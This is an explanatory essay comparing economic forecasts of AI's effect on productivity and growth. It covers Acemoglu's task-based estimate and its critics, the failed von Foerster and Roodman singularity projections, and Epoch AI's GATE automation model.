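| Share of the task that AI could do | Score from Eloundou and colleagues | Weight in Acemoglu's estimate | Weight in Arnon's estimate |
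|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both economists wanted to count a task if AI could do more than half of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half, so he excluded the whole middle category. If Arnon is right, the 19.9% is too low by Acemoglu's own standard, and correcting only that figure would double the estimate to 1.4%.

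Arnon also adds an adoption schedule and lets labor savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. AI's contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then declines as firms run out of tasks to automate. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

Economists at the OECD built their estimates up from individual industries. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in labor productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. An update, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), gives only labor productivity gains, of 0.4 to 1.3 points for highly exposed countries such as the United States.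 The table below converts these to TFP growth using the ratio in the 2024 figures, where labor productivity rises about one and a half times as much as TFP. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) used data on 65 US industries and estimated a gain of up to 0.9 points of TFP growth.

| Estimate | Added TFP growth (percentage points a year) | TFP gain over ten years |
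|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, adjusted for hard tasks | 0.055 | 0.55% |
| Acemoglu, unadjusted | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Arnon, 2025–2035 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, highly exposed countries | about 0.3 to 0.9 | about 3% to 9% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026, United States | up to 0.9 | up to 9% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central estimate | 0.68 | 6.8% |
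| Aghion and Bunel, full range | 0.07 to 1.24 | 0.7% to 12.4% |

The totals ignore compounding, which would add little. The US Congressional Budget Office's estimate for AI is near the bottom of this range, at 0.1 points a year according to the think tank Third Way.

Arnon and the OECD economists also disagree about what happens to the industries that AI improves most. Arnon expects them to take up a growing share of the economy, which increases the effect of AI over time. The OECD economists allow for a Baumol effect, in which prices fall in the fast-improving industries, people spend a smaller share of their income there, and the slow industries increasingly determine overall growth. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between industries, which therefore matters for ten-year estimates as well as for explosive growth.

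### What the formula leaves out

The formula contains none of the feedback behind the γ condition. In the formula, AI makes some tasks cheaper once, TFP rises to a higher level, and growth then returns to its old rate. Even if AI could do every task at no cost and automation were always profitable, the formula would give a gain of only 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year, because it assumes that AI saves nothing on capital. No choice of inputs can produce growth of 30% a year, so a low estimate from this formula is not evidence against explosive growth.

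Acemoglu agrees that much larger gains are possible in principle. In the interview with Lichtenberg, he said that huge gains from automation would require something close to AGI, and that AGI therefore matters a great deal for productivity projections. This is close to the threshold condition in the explosive models, where machines have to do most or all of the work. Unlike many people who use those models, Acemoglu doubts that such AI is near.

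The estimate also omits new tasks, which Acemoglu considers the best route to large gains. AI could let workers offer things that nobody could offer before, instead of doing the same things faster. Acemoglu's example is the podcast, which greatly expanded the demand for news. Some new tasks may be harmful, though. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* discusses the design of algorithms for online manipulation, which can add to measured output while making people worse off. Including new tasks could therefore raise forecast GDP by more than forecast welfare.

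The formula also covers only the production of goods and services, not research. Aghion and Bunel leave research out too, so they describe their estimate as a possible lower bound. They argue that AI could permanently raise the growth rate by helping scientists find ideas, much as calculus helped physicists, but that the effect is hard to quantify and its timing highly uncertain. For example, an AI system can suggest millions of new materials, but scientists still have to make and test them. The best reason for leaving research out is the short horizon, though this reason is weaker for anyone who expects AI to automate much of research within those ten years.

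Aghion and Bunel mention one omitted factor that would lower the estimate rather than raise it. The few large companies that control the data and computing power AI requires could use that control to keep out new competitors. Aghion and Bunel think something similar happened after 2005, when the dominance of companies like Google and Amazon discouraged new firms and productivity growth slowed.

### Acemoglu's replies

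Acemoglu's main reply to higher estimates is that automation raises productivity only by the difference between what the machine costs and what the worker cost. If the machine is only slightly cheaper, or if firms spend the savings on fitting it into their operations, even widespread automation brings small gains. This is a good argument against anyone who infers large gains from the number of tasks AI can do. It is weaker against Aghion and Bunel, whose formula already includes separate terms for profitability and savings.

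The other reply is about what the models can do. In 2024 Acemoglu wrote that physicians could benefit from AI in diagnosis, but only if it became much more reliable. In 2026 he told Lichtenberg that current models can't read a room or make non-obvious connections between fields, and that they fail where human judgment is most valuable. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he also rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years.

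Oddly, though, the forecast has barely changed since 2024. The study of writing tasks used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, and the exposure ratings also date from 2023. The economist Alex Imas describes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* how, by early 2026, AI agents such as Claude Code were taking over work that people had done by hand only weeks before. Even if every current model has the weaknesses that Acemoglu lists, AI should be able to do a larger share of tasks than in 2023 and save more on each one.

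### Newer evidence on the inputs

The savings in the newer experiments in Imas's review vary widely by type of work. In three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, an AI tool increased the number of completed code changes by 26%. People who wrote advertisements with AI produced 73% more per person. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and the screening found 29% more cancers. But a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya found no average effect on revenue or profit, and in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI.

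An average of 27% is plausible for these results, but nearly all of them come from studies of tools that are now out of date. More recent evidence relies mostly on what workers report. In the METR survey described earlier, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would save 29% to 50% of their labor. But workers can be badly wrong about this. The 16 programmers mistakenly believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

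Company-level evidence bears more directly on the forecast. Imas summarizes a 2026 survey of nearly 750 corporate executives whose answers imply that AI raised labor productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected these effects to roughly double in 2026. Since the gains came mainly from new products and better access to customers, and little from added capital, they should be close to gains in TFP. If so, AI raised TFP in one or two years by as much as Acemoglu expects in ten, and Arnon's estimate of 0.01 points for 2025 is far too low.

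The survey's productivity figures are based on revenue, though, and a firm that uses AI to reach more customers may be taking them from a competitor, in which case the gain cancels out across the economy. A Danish study of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations found that two years after ChatGPT came out, chatbot use had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and it ruled out effects larger than 2%. Output per hour, which the study did not measure, could still have risen, but the results suggest that time savings had not yet affected workers' pay or hours.

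### Whether US productivity data can test the estimate

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For the latest quarter alone, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the bureau's annualized figure of 3.6%, which is how much productivity would grow if that quarter's pace lasted a full year. Together, the two figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the other three quarters.

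Growth of 2.1% is close to the long-run average of about 2%. Earlier in 2026 the figures had looked stronger. Imas cites Jason Furman's analysis of revised data, in which productivity had grown by 2.8% over the latest year and by 2.2% a year over the latest six years. Productivity was also 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020. By March both Furman and Imas thought AI was beginning to show up in the statistics. But part of the six-year period came before ChatGPT, so something else must explain at least some of the improvement.

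Neither the strong figures nor the weaker ones can test Acemoglu's estimate, because the predicted effect is tiny compared with the ordinary ups and downs of productivity. Suppose economists knew exactly how fast TFP would grow without AI, and that chance events moved annual growth by about one percentage point in a typical year. Averaging over n years reduces this noise to 1/√n points. Telling Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points from Acemoglu's 0.07 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take

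(2 / 0.61)² ≈ 11 years

If we knew how fast productivity would grow without AI, we would need about 800 years of data to distinguish Acemoglu's estimated effect of 0.07 percentage points a year from no effect. Nobody knows that growth rate, so the test would take even longer.

The figures above also measure output per hour, whereas Acemoglu forecasts TFP, which the bureau reports separately in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*.

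Productivity data could still show that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. If TFP growth stayed a full percentage point higher for ten years and economists could rule out causes other than AI, the gain from AI would be about fourteen times what he expects. Several years of ordinary growth would count against the highest estimates, but not decisively, because the gains could come later. Aghion and Bunel note that factories took about thirty years to benefit from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their machines. Imas points out that firms may become less productive at first, while they spend time and money on reorganization and training that the statistics don't count as output.

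### The case for the method

Aggregate data can't settle the matter soon, so it helps that the estimate consists of four numbers that anyone can check separately. Surveys of firms can show whether AI has affected 5% of tasks or 20%, which can't be seen in total output. The formula also makes it easy to calculate how much a disagreement about the inputs changes the result. Someone who accepts Arnon's exposure of 40% and Aghion and Bunel's profitability of 50%, but keeps Acemoglu's figures for savings and the labor share, gets a gain of 3.1% over ten years.

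The inputs are not completely independent, though. Firms will automate first where they save the most, so average savings in the tasks they automate should be higher than in exposed tasks generally. Multiplying the averages would then underestimate the total. Researchers also tend to study tasks where they expect AI to work, which makes the measured savings too high. Separate evidence on each input can't show which error is larger.

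The same transparency exposes mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's exposure (19.9%) and labor share (57%) but replaces the 27% with a projected productivity gain of 175.1%, based on experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The product is about 20% over ten years, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure. However, the calculation omits the share of exposed tasks that can be profitably automated. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same work. (For a 27% gain the difference is modest, with a saving of 21%.) Using the 64% saving lowers the total to 7.2%, and including Acemoglu's 23% for the share of tasks that are profitable to automate lowers it to 1.7%. Aghion and Bunel's more optimistic share of 50% gives 3.6%.

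## Dated singularities: von Foerster in 1960 and Roodman in 2020

Testing Acemoglu's estimate could take decades, but the date set by another growth forecast has just passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published a formula in which world population becomes infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over eight billion. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a related equation to world output and got a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite.

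### The 1960 curve

Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group thought people might be different because they can communicate and join forces against nature. A larger population would then be better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate would rise with its size. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted the curve

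N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. The denominator reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, which is November 13. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

This was a conditional projection, since the subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. The Science News headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), left out the condition. Roodman takes the exact date as a joke, but von Foerster's article also made a serious argument for birth control. It argued that technology had always kept up with the need for food, so our descendants would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, people would have to cut the birth rate roughly in half, to slightly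 more than two children per family.

### Where the date comes from

The date of a singularity depends on two numbers. Let A be any quantity, such as population or output, whose growth rate is proportional to A^ε and starts at g:

Ȧ/A = g · (A/A₀)^ε

Now define x = (A/A₀)^(−ε), which starts at 1 and falls as A rises. The growth rate of x is −ε times that of A, or −εg/x. Multiplying by x shows that x falls by the same amount, εg, every year. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, after

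1/(εg) years

The earlier formula for the idea production function is the case where ε = φ − 1. When growth starts at 2% a year, the singularity comes after 50 years if ε is 1, 91 years if it is 0.55, and 500 years if it is 0.1.

In the 1960 curve, ε is 1/0.99, or almost exactly 1, so the number of years left is roughly 1 divided by the growth rate. On the curve, population grew by 1.5% a year in 1960, which leaves about 66 years. Actual growth averaged 2% a year in the 1960s, and starting from that rate would have given a date of about 2010. The 1% growth of 2019 gives about 2118. If the equation were right, the size of the population and its growth rate would give the same date. The margin of 5.5 years does not allow for this kind of error, because it assumes that population follows such a curve and measures only how well the data determine it.

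### How the forecast failed

The table compares the curve with what happened.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth over the next decade, curve | Annual growth over the next decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
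| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | | |

Accounts differ on how long the forecast held. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) puts population on track through 1973, while Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and Roodman notes that it has since halved. But by 1970 population was so far above the curve that the curve took another quarter of a century to catch up. Judged by population counts, the forecast would have looked too cautious until the mid-1990s, although the growth rate had clearly departed from the forecast in the 1980s.

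The margin of error runs until 2032. But to reach a singularity that year, population would have to be growing by about 18% a year now.

The forecast failed because people had fewer children. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical version of Roodman's essay, cites UN figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Fertility fell by about as much as von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted, though they had expected this to require deliberate controls such as heavy taxes on larger families.

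### Why population growth sped up and then slowed down

The 1960 article had no economic model behind its curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one from two old ideas. One is that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and a larger population includes more potential inventors. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, technology A grows at a rate proportional to population p:

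Ȧ/A = h · p

The other idea comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so with output of A · p^α, income per person is A/p^(1−α). Whenever income rises above subsistence, more children survive until it falls back. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 3% more people at the same standard of living. Population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

ṗ/p = h · p / (1 − α)

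This is the 1960 equation with an ε of exactly 1. It assumes that φ is 1 in the research equation, but a lower φ doesn't prevent acceleration. In general, if research output is proportional to the number of people,

ε = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

With α at two thirds, ε is still two thirds when φ is 0 and remains positive for any φ above −2. Population growth can therefore explode even if ideas get harder to find, because each discovery increases the number of people looking for the next one.

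In Kremer's data, which go back a million years, each additional billion people raised annual population growth by about 0.52 percentage points. For the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, that relationship implies annual growth of 2.8% and a singularity 36 years later, again in 2026.

Kremer did not draw this conclusion, because the simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology at once. In the fuller model, population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaces it and income per person rises. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children, partly because time spent on children means giving up higher wages, and population growth falls without famine or overcrowding. This fits what happened, but Kremer was writing 25 years after growth had peaked, so the fit is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be.

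A better test uses regions that lost contact. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometer, the Americas came next with 0.36, and Australia had 0.026. Tasmania, where people had no boomerangs and couldn't make fire, had about as many people per square kilometer as Australia, though on better land. Flinders Island's inhabitants had died out. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the four regions still inhabited would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

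Four or five regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. To get from the population of 10,000 BCE to the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer also needed population growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the estimate from world history. The evidence that population has a positive effect on technology is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of that effect.

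### Roodman's random histories

Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used gross world product instead of population because he considered output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is four million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

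His equation has three parts:

change in output Y = s · Y^(1+ε) + δ · Y + random shock

The first part is reinvested output, which makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger. The second allows for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. The shocks represent events like plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last because an economy shrunk by a plague also grows more slowly afterwards.

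Roodman used this equation to simulate alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one simulation and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. The median explosion date is 1527 for histories that start in 10,000 BCE, and 2047 for those that start from actual output in 2019, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance of avoiding an explosion is 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make one possible rather than inevitable. Both that probability and the range around 2047 depend on the equation being correct.

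| Data | Estimate of ε | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with ancient output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with ancient output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World output from 10,000 BCE to 2000 only | 0.60 | 2031 |
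| Same period, with Brad De Long's output estimates | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The equation fits output per person poorly. When fitted to that series, it puts the median explosion before 6600 BCE. Income per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, and an equation with a single variable can't reproduce both. The equation fits total output well in large part because population accounts for most of the growth in output before 1800.

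### How much the ancient data matter

Nobody measured the world's population or output in 5000 BCE. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures both Kremer and Roodman used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman warns that this is partly because authors copy from one another. He also found that a much-cited estimate of 500,000 people for the period before 500,000 BCE was probably an error, because multiplying the density and land area behind it gives 9.65 million.

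The output figures are weaker still. For most dates before 1500, Roodman estimated income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

Kremer and Roodman both answer this criticism. Kremer argues that random errors would hide the acceleration rather than create it. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast. Small populations then appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. He also got similar results with three other sets of population estimates. When Roodman cut the earliest output figures by almost two thirds, and later ones by less, the median date moved by only three years. Raising them by a similar factor moved it four years the other way.

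These replies deal well with random errors and a general bias in one direction. They are less convincing about the shape of the curve between 10,000 BCE and 1700. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. The growth rate only doubled, although there were more than ten times as many people for most of the second period, and an ε of 1 implies a much larger increase.

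The same figures also fit a history of a few sudden jumps, such as the invention of farming and the industrial revolution, with fairly steady growth in between. Robin Hanson modeled history this way in 2000. Roodman tested for jumps by fitting his equation only to the data before each date and checking how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predicted range, and all four figures since 1990 were unexpectedly low. If one law had governed growth all along, such surprises would not come in clusters. These clusters are in the modern part of the series, where the data are good, so better data on the distant past would not remove them.

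### What has happened to 2047

When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median predicted date for the explosion was 2031, or 31 years ahead. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, or 28 years ahead, so the predicted explosion was only three years closer after 19 years.

Under the formula for the date, with ε at 0.55, a singularity 28 years after 2019 requires output to have been growing in 2019 by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Output had actually doubled since 2000, which is 3.7% a year, and using that rate in the formula puts the singularity in about 2068. The model infers growth from the size of the economy, so it keeps predicting growth that doesn't come. Without the random shocks, it implies that output should have risen by about two thirds between 2019 and 2026. Output rose by about 23%, or roughly 3% a year.

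Roodman knew that growth had fallen behind the model, but he thought the slowdown might be a pause, since earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation. He also argued that economists find acceleration easier to explain than steady growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If people are the source of ideas, income growth should have slowed too. But Bloom and his co-authors documented that research effort has grown much faster than population, which can explain steady growth without an underlying tendency toward explosive growth.

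Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite in 2047 or any other year, because new technology takes time to spread, people change their behavior, and the earth receives limited energy. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concluded that the projections show a "long-run tendency of the human system to diverge", upward or downward, and that if the long-term pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. He therefore defended the instability and treated the date as a by-product, but both depend on the same equation, which has done poorly since 1960.

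### What survived the failed date

For population, the predictions of explosive growth and of its date both failed. The claim that the growth rate rises with the number of people is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, and it has been false for more than fifty years.

In Kremer's mechanism, more people produce more ideas, and more output leads to more people. The first link may still hold, and nothing since 1960 refutes it, but the second no longer does. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this is why the singularity never came: the industrial revolution let people turn wealth into machines, but research still needed people, and their number stopped keeping pace with wealth.

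In Roodman's theoretical model, growth can explode for almost any plausible φ if output feeds back into every input, including population. In his example economy, φ only has to be above −8, and he puts φ at about −2 for US data since 1930. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the much stricter γ condition applies instead, and an economy with a φ of −2 fails it unless machines do most of the goods tasks.

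Alexander suggests that AI could restore the link by letting people turn money into researchers again. Models of automated research describe the same feedback loop, except that higher output leads to more chips instead of more children. The date of any resulting singularity would depend on when AI can replace researchers and how much of the rest of the economy it can run, and twelve thousand years of output data contain no information about either.

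## The GATE simulation and its authors' caveats

Some researchers have modeled how companies might build AI that can do people's work, rather than extrapolating from historical output. One of the most detailed of these models is GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025 and which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe in *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation*. Anyone can change the model's assumptions on Epoch's website and get graphs of growth, automation and investment for the coming decades. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Two of the model's authors, Potlogea and Ho, consider this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

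### From investment to automation and back

GATE's predecessor is the model in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He measured progress in "effective compute", computation adjusted for the quality of algorithms. Epoch programmed the model and built a website for it, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson assumed how fast AI investment would grow, whereas GATE calculates how much a society *should* invest, and the results feed back into the economy in a four-step loop.

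First, investment increases compute by funding chips or research on better chips and algorithms. Unlike better chip designs, better algorithms also improve chips already installed. Expanding quickly is very expensive, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers. At the default settings, raising a year's spending 125-fold, from $200 billion to $25 trillion, increases the number of chips added only about fourfold, from about 1.3 to about 5.4 times the existing stock.

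The second step converts compute into automation. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Once training runs pass a certain size, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do about another 15% of tasks, until it can do everything at about 10^36.5 operations. This requirement comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who drew on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. A model can also make up for a training run up to about 300 times smaller by computing for longer on each task.

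Running the AI takes compute too. Replacing one worker takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The compute available in 2025, about 10^28 operations a year, is enough to run ten trillion "digital workers" on the easiest tasks but only ten thousand on the hardest.

In the third step, automation raises output:

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

Here T combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the other tasks can add to T. By default, workers can move freely to those human-only tasks.

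Finally, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, to make people's lifetime well-being as high as possible. The software searches for the best plan by starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it. By default, the planner knows for certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

GATE keeps total factor productivity, A, constant, so it omits AI's effect on general research, which is part of the loop behind the γ condition. This choice was partly practical because, as the *GATE* paper explains, letting AI raise A would often make future consumption unbounded, which is hard to handle in a model that computes the best consumption plan. Growth in GATE comes from accumulating AI workers and capital, whereas Acemoglu's formula counts only one-time cost savings.

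### Why growth takes off so early

Potlogea and Ho expected explosive growth at full automation but were surprised by how early growth accelerated. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they define as explosive, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks.

A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose AI labor is plentiful in every automated task, and machines take over a fraction θ of the *remaining* tasks each year. With the capital stock fixed, output in GATE then grows at

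0.65 · θ · (1 − ρ)/(−ρ)

This is the formula for automation from Aghion, Jones and Jones, multiplied by labor's weight in production. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which makes growth 1.65 times θ. According to Epoch AI's documentation, training compute has recently grown by about five orders of magnitude per decade. On that trend, AI would take over about 7.6% of all tasks each year once automation is under way. When AI already does 30% of tasks, that is 11% of the remaining tasks, and growth is about 18% a year. New capital would add to this growth.

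The table shows how the result changes with ρ, using the ends of Epoch's range as well as the default.

| ρ (elasticity of substitution) | Growth if workers move freely | Growth if workers cannot change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (0.83) | 42% | 35% |
| −0.65 (0.61) | 18% | 11% |
| −5 (0.17) | 8% | 1.4% |

Potlogea and Ho concluded that skeptics overrate bottlenecks between tasks, since even much stricter ones usually don't prevent a large acceleration in GATE. The middle column supports them, because 8% growth would still be extraordinary for the world economy. But the acceleration disappears if both the tasks are hard to substitute and displaced workers can't move into the ones holding back output.

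The pace of automation matters even more. If AI took over 1% of all tasks a year instead of 7.6%, growth in the default case would be about 2.4%. The claim that growth exceeds 20% at 30% automation therefore depends on how fast automation is assumed to happen, as well as on bottlenecks. That assumption comes from the line that converts compute into automated tasks, for which Epoch says it has only weak evidence.

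### How far the dates move

Epoch considers the compute required for full automation one of the most important inputs, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations. Changing this number alone moves the date of full automation by sixteen years, even if training compute stays on the same trend.

| Compute for full automation | Automation rises above 10% | Full automation | Share of all tasks newly automated each year |
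|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2026 | 2034 | 11% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 2029 | 2041 | 7.6% |
| 10^41 | 2033 | 2050 | 5.4% |

GATE's own default path is faster, because the planner spends far more than the trend implies. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), gives only broad results. Even under conservative assumptions, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, growth is 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year.

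Investment frictions also affect the projected path. How steeply costs rise as the chip supply expands depends on an exponent that Epoch sets at 4, with a range of 3 to 5. If the world tries to add as many chips in one year as it already has, each chip costs 10 times the normal price at the default, 4.3 times at the low end and 24 times at the high end. No historical data cover expansions this fast.

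Epoch also lists the returns to hardware and software research among the inputs that matter most, but its two descriptions of the model give different values for them. The documentation gives returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, while the default exponents in the paper imply about 1.8 and 0.44. They differ partly because the paper adjusts one exponent for the rising cost of researchers when spending grows, and leaves the other unadjusted. For software, the two figures lie on opposite sides of 1, the threshold at which progress in software alone would begin to accelerate.

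The calculation can also go wrong. Epoch AI warns users that some results may be errors in the search for the best plan, and suggests changing a parameter slightly to see whether the results jump. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho writes that GATE has more than forty parameters and that the optional features can make it especially unstable. To test AI agents, he asked Claude Code to rebuild the GATE website from the paper and the original page. The copy showed far lower growth than the official version. Ho suspected a mistake in the copy, which is plausible, but someone using the paper's numbers could get different results without making a mistake.

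### Which results the authors trust

In GATE's documentation, Epoch calls the results "conditional forecasts" that don't represent its own expectations, and describes the quantitative ones as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the qualitative ones. In the launch announcement, it also advises against reading the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho call their two main conclusions "qualitative updates": AI can accelerate growth more easily than they had thought, and much larger investments in AI could be justified.

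The paper is less careful in places. It calls the website's results forecasts, and it suggests that the planner's choices may be "a reasonable forecast of how the future may unfold" if the important markets are competitive. But the model uses the planner to find the best plan, and competitive markets would follow that plan only under strong conditions, such as developers capturing the full benefits of their research.

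To see whether the first conclusion was robust, Potlogea and Ho turned on three optional features that make the model's predictions more conservative. One is an "R&D wedge", which lowers the returns to research to represent benefits that developers can't capture. Another has investors believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. With all three turned on, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

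The result at 40% is informative, since all three features can slow the economy before that point, but the result at full automation is much less so. The investors' doubts are always wrong in this test, because AI eventually automates everything. Once it has, whether people can move between tasks no longer matters, since no tasks depend on them. Only the R&D wedge could still make a difference, and it mainly delays progress. The test therefore mostly confirms that full automation leads to explosive growth, which the model's structure already implied.

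Potlogea and Ho warn that if modelers keep adding bottlenecks, at some point they are just forcing the result they consider plausible. They also point out that GATE leaves out robots and the slow spread of new technology, which could hold growth back, as well as general productivity growth and a software intelligence explosion, which could speed it up. These omissions make it hard to say which way the model is biased overall, though they don't necessarily cancel out.

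The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the GATE paper for Epoch, thought it would become a benchmark for how economists represent AI technology. But GATE uses a single, constant ρ for all pairs of tasks, and Golub warned that many qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs across the economy. For example, AI that helps experienced professionals today might later supervise or replace them.

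### The $25 trillion test

In its first year, GATE recommends an amount of investment that anyone can compare with actual spending. Potlogea and Ho report that the best plan for 2025 puts $25 trillion into AI, about 24% of world output. (The March announcement gives 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year.)

| | AI investment in one year |
|---|---|
| Actual spending in 2024, as Epoch estimated it for the model | about $0.2 trillion |
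| Actual capital spending of the five largest US technology firms in 2025 | $0.38 trillion |
| Actual AI capital spending in 2026 | approaching $1 trillion |
| GATE for 2025, with the R&D wedge and uncertain investors | about $16 trillion |
| GATE for 2025, default | $25 trillion |

The 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's research on who uses the world's AI chips. The recommended investment for 2025 is about 65 times what the five firms spent that year, though the firms' total leaves out other companies and includes some spending unrelated to AI. The recommended investment is also at least 25 times what the whole AI industry is spending in 2026.

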